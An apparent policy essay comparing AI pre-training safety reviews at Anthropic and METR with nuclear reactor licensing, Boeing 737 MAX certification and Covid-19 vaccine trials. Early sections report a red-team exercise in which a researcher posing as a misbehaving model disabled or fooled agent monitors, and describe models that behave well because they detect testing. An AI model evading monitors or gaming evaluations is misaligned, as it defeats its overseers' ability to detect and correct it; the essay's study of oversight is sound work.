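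On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, workspace, and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. People with that access could check much more than outsiders can. They could probably find out when the company had planned to start the postponed training run and what it has fixed since.

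Even then, the public would get only part of the evidence. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's assessment of AI-assisted research at the company, saying that the information could help other AI developers. It let METR describe the redactions that mattered for METR's conclusions, so readers can see how much of METR's judgment they have to take on trust. They can't do this for the company's own statements.

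### METR's review of October 2026

Before this closer access took effect, METR had reviewed part of the August Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

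In an argument made up of eight claims, Anthropic says that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It adds that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in any case, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining cases from causing a catastrophe. The company rated the overall risk "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog post about the report, points out that the previous rating was "very low".

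METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models Anthropic had in July were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put much less weight on their alignment training or the safeguards around them. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

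This matters for the postponed run because Anthropic expects its next model to be more powerful. The argument METR found most convincing, that the current models have limited capabilities, will be weaker for that model, so Anthropic will have to rely more on the arguments METR found unconvincing. Anthropic's report also lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which no test of the current models can rule out.

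The review was also late. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the Risk Report covers events only up to July 15. METR's review appeared 97 days later, on October 20, after Anthropic had introduced Mythos 5.1. According to Mowshowitz, the trust that helps oversee the company could have asked for an outside review of the report but had not. METR's review could not influence the company's decisions about the models it described, though it can still influence the next decision.

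### Questions that more time would not settle

Extra time would have improved several of these reviews, as METR itself said about Mythos 5. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving AI model and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that a real model would find this much harder, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had had access to the notes and brainstorming behind the attack. A tester with only a week of outside access could have learned almost none of this.

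Tests of misalignment also often fail because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave well for that reason alone, and a longer test of the same kind just produces more good behavior. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which it reviewed in March 2026, was about this problem. Apollo Research had the same problem during its 12 days with the model. Opus 4.6 remarked so often that it was probably in a test that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, so it gave no formal verdict.

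Capability tests can also stop being useful. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether a model could automate research had saturated. Models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, so the company would have learned nothing new by running them for another month.

Anthropic's February report had relied partly on a survey of its staff about what Opus 4.6 could do. METR reviewed the report that May and found the sample too small and the questions too coarse. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, such as METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. A review before release could not have used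 that evidence, and METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's original evidence alone.

Greater access does not always produce an answer either. For its November reviews, METR had a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and much other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. Anthropic said in the fall that it met the threshold. METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too.

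In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) concluded from cases like these that people who talk about outsiders "verifying" and "auditing" safety are getting ahead of the science, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A company may report good results on alignment tests, but nobody can easily tell whether its training just taught the model to pass them. Auditors would need a standard for judging safety however much time they had.

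Some failures have nothing to do with the tests. Anthropic disclosed in August that a gap in the classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had gone unnoticed for 11 months. Finding it would have required ongoing checks that the classifiers were working, not new science or a longer testing period before release.

Six weeks is enough time to fix many security flaws, and Anthropic says it has already found and fixed more than 18,000 in its internal systems. Engineers can check whether a particular security flaw is gone, but they have no comparable check for alignment. If METR is right that Anthropic's methods might miss a higher risk, the company could be satisfied in January even though the risk is higher than it thinks.

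### Rivals a few months behind

The people who run an internal safety review work for the company that a delay would hurt. "A six-week delay is very substantial", Amodei wrote, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. In 2025, the Financial Times' sources said OpenAI had shortened its tests because of the same competition.

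Large spending commitments add to the pressure. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing. Paid over ten years, that is almost $1 billion a week, and Anthropic needs models that customers will pay for to cover it. The company can keep the chips busy during a delay, but it cannot easily postpone the bills. Amodei replied that this was ordinary business. That is fair, but even if nobody mentions the bills, a reviewer inside the company who recommends waiting is asking it to delay revenue it needs to pay them.

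Anthropic also has to answer to shareholders. It had raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), and it announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened that morning. This is weak evidence that investors welcome caution, since rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated over the weekend, but it does suggest that a company can announce a short delay without an immediate fall in its share price. A delay of six months, or one that let a competitor take the lead, would be a much harder test of investors' support.

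In June, Anthropic urged caution while continuing to compete. According to a timeline in The Next Web, it filed confidentially for its share offering on June 1, called for a coordinated slowdown among the leading companies on June 5, and on June 9 released Claude Fable 5, which took first place on the major benchmarks. The same day, METR published its inconclusive tests of Mythos 5, the model on which Fable 5 was based.

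Amodei's own theory makes such choices harder for an internal reviewer. He believes that a careful company influences its rivals most when it is ahead, and he admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. If he is right, losing the lead would hurt safety as well as sales, so executives deciding whether to proceed can cite safety as a reason to do so.

OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its own safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly disclose that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and it would decide this just after a rival had released a new model.

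## Nuclear reactors: review with a fixed deadline

A nuclear company in the United States needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates civilian nuclear power, to build a reactor and to run it, so the company cannot end a safety review on its own. For years the NRC's review schedules were not binding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to adopt an 18-month limit. The first commercial reactor it approved after that was TerraPower's 345-megawatt reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, which is designed to use liquid sodium instead of water as a coolant.

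### Two permissions for one reactor

Work on a license begins before a company applies. The company describes its design to NRC staff and can send them reports on single topics to evaluate in advance. TerraPower's team had worked with the staff for more than four years by the time the company got its permit, according to Bleizeffer (2026) in *Wyoming nuclear power plant receives federal approval for reactor construction*. The NRC also read a draft of TerraPower's application and found that it generally contained what a formal application should, with some exceptions.

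TerraPower filed its application on March 28, 2024. The NRC's staff took 54 days to accept it for detailed review, then examined the preliminary design and the environmental effects at the same time. A separate panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also reported on safety. Finally, the NRC's commissioners held a hearing, which the law requires even for an uncontested application like this one. They sent nine written questions to the staff and the company. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2026) explains that the commissioners considered whether the staff's review was good enough to support a permit, but did not repeat it.

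| Step | Dates at Kemmerer | What the NRC can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Talks before the application | At least two years, until March 2024 | Nothing |
| Acceptance | March 28 to May 21, 2024 | The start of detailed review |
| Safety and environmental reviews | May 2024 to November 2025 | Nothing directly; the staff make a recommendation |
| Construction permit | Commission approval on March 4, 2026 | Construction of the reactor |
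| Operating license | After a separate application | Operation of the reactor |

In May 2025 the staff granted an exemption that allowed construction of the "energy island" to start without waiting for the permit. The energy island is the separate area where molten salt stores the reactor's heat and turbines turn it into electricity.

### The 18-month limit

Congress had already pushed for faster licensing in the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which gave the NRC new powers to hire people directly, pay them more and award bonuses. Trump's *Executive Order 14300* of May 23, 2025 added deadlines. It contrasted recent licensing with the years from 1954 to 1978, when the country authorized 133 reactors that companies later completed.

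The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* gives the NRC at most 18 months to reach a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor. The NRC charges applicants for its work by the hour, and the order calls for enforcing the deadline with fixed caps on the total fees. Once a review reached the cap, the agency could no longer bill the applicant for further work. The idea is sensible, because an agency that can bill for every extra hour has little financial reason to hurry. But the cap would apply equally to hours spent on needless paperwork and hours spent on a safety question that the applicant has not answered.

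The NRC is still turning the order into rules, including its review deadlines, and has missed the November 2026 deadline to finish. It had 18 months to do so (White House, *Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). The agency proposed a 553-page rewrite of reactor licensing that summer (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). In September its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the overhaul would continue "well into next year" (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026).

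### How the staff saved nine months

In June 2024 the staff planned to finish reviewing TerraPower's application in August 2026. In February 2025 they moved the date to June 2026, and in July to December 31, 2025. On December 1 the NRC (2025) announced that they had finished, a month ahead of the last target. Of the nine months saved, two came from the February change, before Trump's order, and seven came after the order. TerraPower (2025) cited the order when it welcomed the July date. The staff had also taken the order into account, although they later wrote that it did not cover this application.

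The NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025) attributes the saving to a core team, heavy reliance on audits and shorter written findings. The agency's lawyers read only the chapters that the staff chose for their legal risk, and the environmental statement was a third of the usual length. According to the NRC's *Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1 Construction Permit Application Review Status* (2025), the largest single change to the schedule, six months, came mainly from streamlining the reviews by managers and the advisory committee.

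These reasons include neither extra staff nor AI, although an NRC official said in June 2026 that AI tools were shortening the agency's reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). Early engagement probably helped, since the staff already knew the design when the application arrived. But they still had to review 13 of TerraPower's reports on single topics alongside the application, so a good deal of the work meant to come before the application was done during its review.

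Some of the time savings look harmless. In an audit, reviewers can question a company's engineers in a meeting and settle small points on the spot. The faster review still led to changes in the plant. TerraPower revised its approach to earthquake protection because of the staff's questions. To protect two archaeological sites, it also agreed to change its plans for a parking lot and a utility corridor, which was easy because it had not built either yet.

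The cuts to second readings are more worrying, because managers, lawyers and outside experts may catch what the staff miss. The advisory committee signed its report on November 16, 2025. Three days later TerraPower replaced parts of two chapters of its safety analysis, and the staff still completed their evaluation that month. After publishing the final environmental statement, the staff realized that one exemption needed environmental analysis. They added the analysis to a later document and concluded that it changed nothing. Both episodes are the sort of thing that happens when a review is short of time, though neither shows that the reactor is unsafe.

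The NRC (2026) said its technical review took less than 18 months. But the order's limit applies to the final decision, which came more than 21 months after the staff accepted the application. The commissioners needed three months after the staff finished. If they keep that pace, the staff will have to complete future reviews in about 15 months to meet the limit.

Even so, TerraPower got its permit five months before the staff had first planned to finish its review. Construction officially began in April 2026, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026). TerraPower expects to finish building by February 28, 2031, according to the NRC. That is almost seven years after it applied, so five months is a small part of the whole schedule.

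### Questions left for the operating license

Edwin Lyman, the director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, thinks the staff could only have finished so quickly by hiding or postponing serious problems. His main example in the group's *NRC’s Rushed Approval of Bill Gates’ Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor* (2025) is containment. A conventional American reactor sits inside a strong structure that should hold radioactive material after an accident. TerraPower instead plans a "functional containment", a series of barriers that starts with the metal around the fuel. He quotes the staff as saying they "did not come to a final determination" on whether this would be adequate. If it is not, he argues, adding a containment building after construction has begun would be "utterly impractical".

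The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards knew about this problem and still supported the permit. Its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2025) noted that the reactor would run at close to atmospheric pressure, so little force would push radioactive material out. The committee expected less overall risk than from earlier sodium reactors, even though TerraPower's barriers could leak more. But it also listed many matters for the operating license, including sodium fires, earthquakes, the passive cooling system and the safety margins. It called the device that passes heat from sodium to molten salt "one of the least mature elements of the plant". TerraPower's estimate of accident risks does not yet cover earthquakes, internal fires, floods or high winds.

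Postponing such questions is legal, and the practice predates the deadline. The NRC's rules let it approve construction based on a preliminary design if the remaining questions can reasonably wait and the company has a plan to answer them. The commissioners said that their decision did not approve the design. Lyman is therefore objecting partly to licensing a reactor in two steps, and nine more months might not have produced a final design to judge.

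The deadline may still have led the staff to leave some questions for the second step. In July 2025 they listed materials qualification among the unresolved topics. The permit requires TerraPower to send annual reports on how structural materials perform in service, and to assess by the end of 2026 how they might degrade. With more time, the staff might have required some of those results before the permit was issued.

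Those two requirements are among six conditions the staff attached to the permit. TerraPower must also map the rock under the plant as it digs, report each year on reactions between sodium and salt, and tell the NRC when an expert panel meets to judge the final safety analysis. Before construction, it had to name someone to oversee quality who was sufficiently independent of cost and schedule. That is a good rule, though the NRC's own fees are supposed to depend on its schedule.

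The conditions will give the NRC earlier warning of trouble, but a finished building will still be hard to change. The Union of Concerned Scientists puts the cost of the plant at $10 billion, with up to $2 billion coming from the Energy Department. The NRC can legally refuse an operating license after TerraPower has spent that money, but doing so would be much harder than refusing the construction permit, just as ruling against xAI's turbines became harder once Grok depended on them.

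### Fewer reviewers and a dispute over the rules

The NRC has been losing the people it needs for fast reviews. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a net loss of about 500 NRC staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. Congress had provided tools to prevent this, but in two years the agency awarded $335,000 in bonuses to 18 people and used none of its new hiring and pay powers, according to the GAO's *Nuclear Power*. Officials said they first had to reorganize the agency and work out which staff it needed.

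Trump's order, by contrast, told the agency to cut staff as it reorganized, according to an official summary of *Executive Order 14300*. Hiring was a problem even before the order, as the GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023) described. The NRC may find it hard to repeat its record at Kemmerer, where it could concentrate a core team on one prominent project. It expects a big increase in applications and will have to divide its experts among them.

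Some of those experts have objected to how their managers read the rules. In 2025 two senior nuclear engineers and a branch chief refused to endorse a letter to GE-Hitachi about another reactor, the BWRX-300. They argued that the letter relaxed the agency's 50-year-old interpretation of a safety rule, and that such a change should go through public rulemaking. A more senior official consulted a technical expert and the agency's lawyers, then left the letter unchanged, though the three still disagreed.

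The NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process* (2025) file records all this, but the agency blacked out most of the technical content, so outsiders can't judge who was right. The objection also predates Trump's order and doesn't concern TerraPower, so it is poor evidence about the 18-month limit. The case does show that NRC reviewers can put a disagreement on the public record and that management can overrule them.

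### Test reactors by the Fourth of July

The fastest approvals have come from outside the NRC. In another May 2025 order, Trump told the Energy Department to use its own authorization process to get at least three test reactors to criticality by July 4, 2026. Criticality is the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, according to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for US microreactor under DOE programme*. The department can authorize reactors for purposes such as research but cannot license commercial ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *First reactor in Trump pilot program hits milestone*.

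Four companies met the July 4 deadline. Antares reached criticality first, on June 4, followed later that month by Valar Atomics, whose founder said its site in Utah had been empty nine months earlier. Deployable Energy reached criticality on June 30 and Aalo Atomics in the early hours of July 4, according to Nuclear News' *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4* (2026). Deployable belonged to a sister program, so Aalo's reactor was the pilot program's third, and it reached criticality on the last possible day. Oklo followed on August 5, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026).

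Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), of the energy policy group ClearPath, said the goal had proved conservative and called such programs the fastest way to get from a design to a demonstration. The results do show that companies can build small test reactors, and officials can authorize them, much faster than most people in the industry expected.

The Antares and Deployable tests provide less evidence about how quickly anyone can safely review a power plant. They ran at "zero power", with a chain reaction too weak to produce useful heat. They created little radioactive material, so an accident would have done far less harm than one at Kemmerer. When Antares succeeded, the Department of Energy (2026) expected electricity only from later reactors, in 2027 and beyond.

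The tests may be most useful for later licensing. Several of the developers expected to begin applying to the NRC by the end of 2026, and the administration hopes their test data will speed up those reviews. Measurements from a working reactor could replace some calculations that reviewers would otherwise have to check, which would save time without requiring them to skip any questions.

### A design and a dose limit

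The reviewers at Kemmerer had a preliminary design to examine and agreed limits to compare it with, while people who assess the risks of an AI model before pretraining have neither.

TerraPower's safety analysis compares the likely frequency of each accident with the radiation dose it would cause. The rarer the accident, the larger the permitted dose. The method sets no dose limit for accidents expected less than once in two million years, but the company must still consider them. TerraPower said it would examine anything that might happen at least once in ten million years, and any accident, however rare, that would expose someone at the edge of the site to more than 1,000 rem over 30 days, a dose that would normally be fatal. The advisory committee complained that the application did not make clear what result would be acceptable for these accidents. Regulators can also change the limits,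 and the NRC has proposed revising one of its radiation rules. But for most accidents, the company and the reviewers know which calculation is in dispute and what result would settle it.

A reviewer of a planned AI model has little more than a compute budget and a predicted loss to examine, and no regulator has set a figure for acceptable risk. The reviewer could easily meet a fixed deadline, because they could stop at any point without leaving a required calculation unfinished. By contrast, when the NRC's staff ran out of time or information on containment, they had to write that they had not reached a final determination, and Lyman could quote that statement.

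## The Boeing 737 MAX: review delegated to the builder

TerraPower had to satisfy government reviewers. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also authorizes a manufacturer's own employees to check on the agency's behalf whether a plane meets federal safety rules. Under this system, known as delegated certification, Boeing employees did part of the review of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

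### Reviewers on Boeing's payroll

A company with this authority sets up a unit to do certification work for the agency. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as an independent group that represents the FAA within the company. Its members examine parts of a new design before the FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design as a whole. They can also issue an airworthiness certificate for each finished plane, which confirms that it is safe to operate.

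The FAA delegates partly because it has too few engineers. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the agency still struggled with limited engineering resources two years after the crashes. A manufacturer's engineers also know their design better than an outsider could after months of study. The FAA (2025) argued that letting Boeing sign the certificates for finished planes gives government inspectors more time to watch critical stages of assembly.

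### Competing with Airbus

Boeing developed the MAX under pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo. The fullest account of what went wrong is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it in harsh language, but much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and presentations.

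Boeing's senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the program, called it an "excitement generator" and said one of the program's mantras was "the value of a day". In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one set of electronics tests to lower costs. After the first flight in 2016, it gave the chief project engineer stock options for keeping to the schedule.

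Boeing also had a financial reason to make the MAX look familiar. It presented the plane as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, and wanted 737 pilots to be able to fly it without simulator training. If the FAA required that training, Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane. Southwest had ordered 200 and had options on 191 more, so the requirement could cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

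### Eleven months without notice

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. If a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one.

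In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. Boeing said it had not been required to share the documents that recorded the result.

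In June 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the meeting notes, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's delegated representatives agreed with the plan.

On March 30, 2016, Leverkuhn and the chief project engineer approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail surface further at low speed. Boeing did not reassess the system or analyze what would happen if parts of it failed. A few hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

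The FAA certified the plane on March 8, 2017, more than eleven months after the redesign. That was probably enough time to re-examine one system, if the FAA's engineers had known they needed to. Boeing's staff did notice the danger. In December 2015, one delegated employee asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. After a test flight in June 2016, a delegated employee told colleagues of a concern about faulty readings and a system that worked against the pilot. The colleagues discounted it, and the employee did not inform the FAA.

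The House committee concluded that cost, schedule and production pressures undermined the plane's safety. The evidence of pressure is strong, but it doesn't follow that the FAA mainly needed more time. Boeing's largest documented incentive was to avoid simulator training, and it would have had that incentive on a relaxed schedule too. If the FAA had spent another six months reviewing the version of MCAS it knew about, it could still have missed the version Boeing installed.

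The Department of Transportation's inspector general confirmed in a 2021 audit that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the system until after the first accident. But the auditors also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so better enforcement of the existing rules would not have been enough.

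Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. Other mistakes contributed. A mechanic had fitted the refurbished sensor the day before, and the previous crew, which had regained control by cutting power to the tail surface, did not record doing so. On March 10, 2019, the same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 six minutes after takeoff, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. The US grounding lasted 20 months.

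### What the 2020 law changed

In 2016, during the busiest period of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its delegated staff about pressure. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These employees were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing had chosen them and controlled their careers.

Congress addressed this in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each new person a manufacturer chooses for its delegated unit. Supervisors at companies that build large passenger planes can be fined for interfering with the unit's work. These companies must also give the FAA safety-critical information directly, including how a system that moves the plane without a pilot's command can fail, and must disclose any later design change that would materially alter that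 information. A manufacturer that redesigned a system like MCAS today would therefore have to tell the FAA even if its delegated staff saw no problem.

The act also led the FAA to convene an expert panel on safety at Boeing. Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality* reports that the company has since given delegated staff an independent reporting structure and added dozens of senior managers to support it. It also says a growing share of these employees feel free from interference, but gives no percentages.

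For the smaller MAX 7, the FAA took back some of the most sensitive work, and performed or directly reviewed much of the work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilots' reactions. It approved the plane in August 2026, after what the FAA (2026) called almost a decade of extensive review. Boeing also had to redesign the engine's anti-ice system, so the long wait does not measure how much time delegation saves.

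But moving work back to the government doesn't guarantee independence. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts on lightning protection for the Boeing 787. The Senate Commerce Committee found that, during the MAX's recertification, Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations remain open. One asks the FAA to update its rule on changed versions of existing planes, under which the MAX entered service.

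### A limit on monthly production

On January 5, 2024, a panel that fills an unused exit (a door plug) blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 during an Alaska Airlines flight. The crew landed safely. Investigators linked the accident to missing bolts and to inadequate training and oversight at Boeing, according to Flying's *Boeing Allowed to Increase 737 Max Production*.

The FAA had issued every MAX's airworthiness certificate itself since 2019, so this plane had passed a final government check. That supports the agency's argument for spending more time on the assembly line, where an inspector is more likely to notice a missing bolt. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) reports that a six-week audit after the accident found problems with how Boeing controlled its manufacturing process and handled parts.

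The FAA (2024) also refused to let Boeing build the MAX faster or open new production lines until it was satisfied that the company had resolved its quality problems. This capped production at 38 planes a month. The Reuters article *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026) called the cap unprecedented.

| Date | MAX planes per month | Basis for the rate |
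|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 38 | FAA cap after the accident |
| October 2025 | 42 | FAA reviews of the production lines |
| May 2026 | 47 | Further FAA reviews, after Boeing had tested its system at that rate |
| Second half of 2027 (Boeing's target) | 52 | Would need another approval, a working fourth line and steady supplies |

AirInsight reported that Boeing and the FAA agreed on six indicators, which they check monthly, to govern increases in the production rate. They include parts shortages, hours spent redoing work, and jobs left unfinished when a plane leaves the factory. These numbers should worsen when a line runs too fast, and they can worsen well before an accident. Boeing produces much of the data, so the FAA sends its own inspectors to review the lines before each increase. Yamat and Funk (2025) reported that the inspectors conducted extensive reviews before the first increase,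 which came 21 months after the cap.

The second took only seven months. Chief executive Kelly Ortberg has said that Boeing will raise the rate in steps of five, about six months apart, according to AviationPros. Boeing has good reason to want larger steps. It had more than 6,200 commercial planes on order at the end of April 2026, and new MAX customers would have to wait until the 2030s.

Approval for a higher rate has not meant that Boeing could sustain it. Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (May 2026) reported that Ortberg expected to reach a monthly rate of 47 within a couple of months. In October he said that stabilizing production at that rate would take until 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. The cap no longer limits Boeing's output. The delay still supports raising the rate in small steps, because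 neither the company's trial nor the FAA's review predicted how long the factory would need.

The FAA has kept separate control over new production lines. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported in November that the agency had added the fourth line, in Everett, Washington, to Boeing's production certificate. Boeing must still pass the final part of an FAA audit before it can deliver planes from there.

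While production grew, the FAA tested whether it could trust Boeing to issue final certificates again. From September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued them in alternating weeks for some MAX and 787 planes. After eight months of comparable quality findings, the FAA returned the job to Boeing in July 2026. Boeing's staff knew that the agency was comparing results, which may have made them more careful than usual. Still, the comparison was a much better basis for delegation than the company's reputation.

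### AI companies as their own reviewers

Like Boeing's delegated staff, an AI company's internal safety reviewers know the product and work for its maker, but they don't represent a regulator. Part of a delegated Boeing employee's job is to disclose dangerous test results to the FAA, while a safety reviewer at an AI company normally reports to the executives who will decide whether to proceed. Formal delegation would be stricter than what most AI companies have now.

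Delegation could also be the only practical way to review many models. The European AI Office's 36 people could not repeat the tests of every large developer, and the companies have the models, the computing power and most of the experts. The MAX case partly supports relying on insiders. A Boeing employee asked about the single sensor almost three years before the first crash, and an FAA engineer who knew the system less well might never have thought to ask. Delegation failed when the concern stayed inside the company. An AI regulator could require internal reviewers to send it serious concerns directly and protect them from managers who object.

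The regulator would also need to know about later changes. Europe's notification rule has the same gap that let the stronger 2016 version of MCAS escape review, since a developer can strengthen a model with reinforcement learning after giving notice. A duty to report any change that would alter the risk assessment would fit AI better than one that depends on the date of pretraining.

Checking a company's own reviewers is harder for AI than for aircraft. FAA engineers could have compared Boeing's ten-second result with the four seconds in their own guidance. Without such a number for AI risks, officials could receive an honestly reported result and not know whether it called for action. The FAA could also compare its findings with Boeing's over hundreds of planes built to the same designs. An AI company may release only a few frontier models in eight months, each different from the last. Outside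 evaluators, including those embedded in a company, could instead repeat a random sample of its tests on each model. That would show whether the company reports its results accurately, but not whether it chose the right tests.

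## Covid-19 vaccines: review alongside development

A vaccine maker tests its own product, as Boeing does, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says in advance what evidence it expects and then checks the data itself. In 2020 companies produced that evidence faster than ever before. According to BioCentury, no vaccine against a new pathogen had previously gone from discovery to approval in under four years. The FDA authorized two Covid-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus.

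### The usual order

A company normally starts by testing candidate vaccines in cells and animals. Before it gives one to people, it must send the FDA evidence that a trial would be reasonably safe, and the agency has 30 days to object. Phase 1 then looks for side effects in a small group, usually fewer than 100 healthy volunteers. Phase 2 can enroll up to several hundred people, and phase 3 can enroll thousands. If the results are good, the company applies for a license.

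Companies go one step at a time partly for financial reasons. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that two companies said every phase is costly, especially the later ones, and that each phase helps them judge whether the next will succeed. A pause between phases for this reason mainly protects the company's budget, so a government can shorten it by paying.

### What Operation Warp Speed changed

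The Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint program of the health and defense departments, on May 15, 2020. It aimed for 300 million doses, the first by January 2021. The program backed six vaccines based on three technologies, in case one technology failed. It had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020.

Some of that money let companies start large-scale production while trials were still running. If a vaccine had failed, they would have thrown its doses away. Pfizer took less public money for development than its rivals. Its $1.95 billion deal (ANCOR, *Covid-19 Vaccine Trials*, 2022) was an order for doses, so the company itself would have borne the cost of a failed trial.

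In *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*, Simunaci quotes Moncef Slaoui, the program's chief scientist, as saying his team had worked out which parts of development "we can accelerate and those we shouldn't". Much of the acceleration came from overlapping the trial phases. All six companies that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before finishing phase 1, but only after looking at safety and antibody data from a small group. One company reviewed its phase 2 data in three weeks instead of the usual six months.

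Some of the shortcuts did reduce what the companies knew. At least half of the companies began human trials before completing certain animal studies, relying on results from similar vaccines or running the animal studies alongside the trials. One company skipped the search for the lowest effective dose and accepted that it might be giving people more vaccine than they needed.

Regulators also started reviewing data before they had a complete application, which the European Medicines Agency calls rolling review. The agency began reviewing the Pfizer-BioNTech data on October 6, 2020, almost eleven weeks before it recommended the vaccine. In the United States, Pfizer sent the FDA some of its manufacturing data shortly before it applied, according to *Emergency Use Authorization Overview and Considerations for COVID-19 Vaccines* (Fink, 2020). The FDA had also been advising companies on what data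 it would need.

### The Pfizer-BioNTech trial

Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech combined all three phases in one trial. Most of the dates below come from the FDA's (2020) briefing document for its outside advisers.

| Event | Date in 2020 | Days after first participant |
|---|---|---|
| First participant | April 29 | 0 |
| Main phase begins | July 27 | 89 |
| FDA publishes its follow-up rule | October 6 | 160 |
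| Data cutoff for the first efficacy analysis | November 4 | 189 |
| Data cutoff for the final efficacy analysis | November 14 | 199 |
| Application for emergency authorization | November 20 | 205 |
| Advisers meet | December 10 | 225 |
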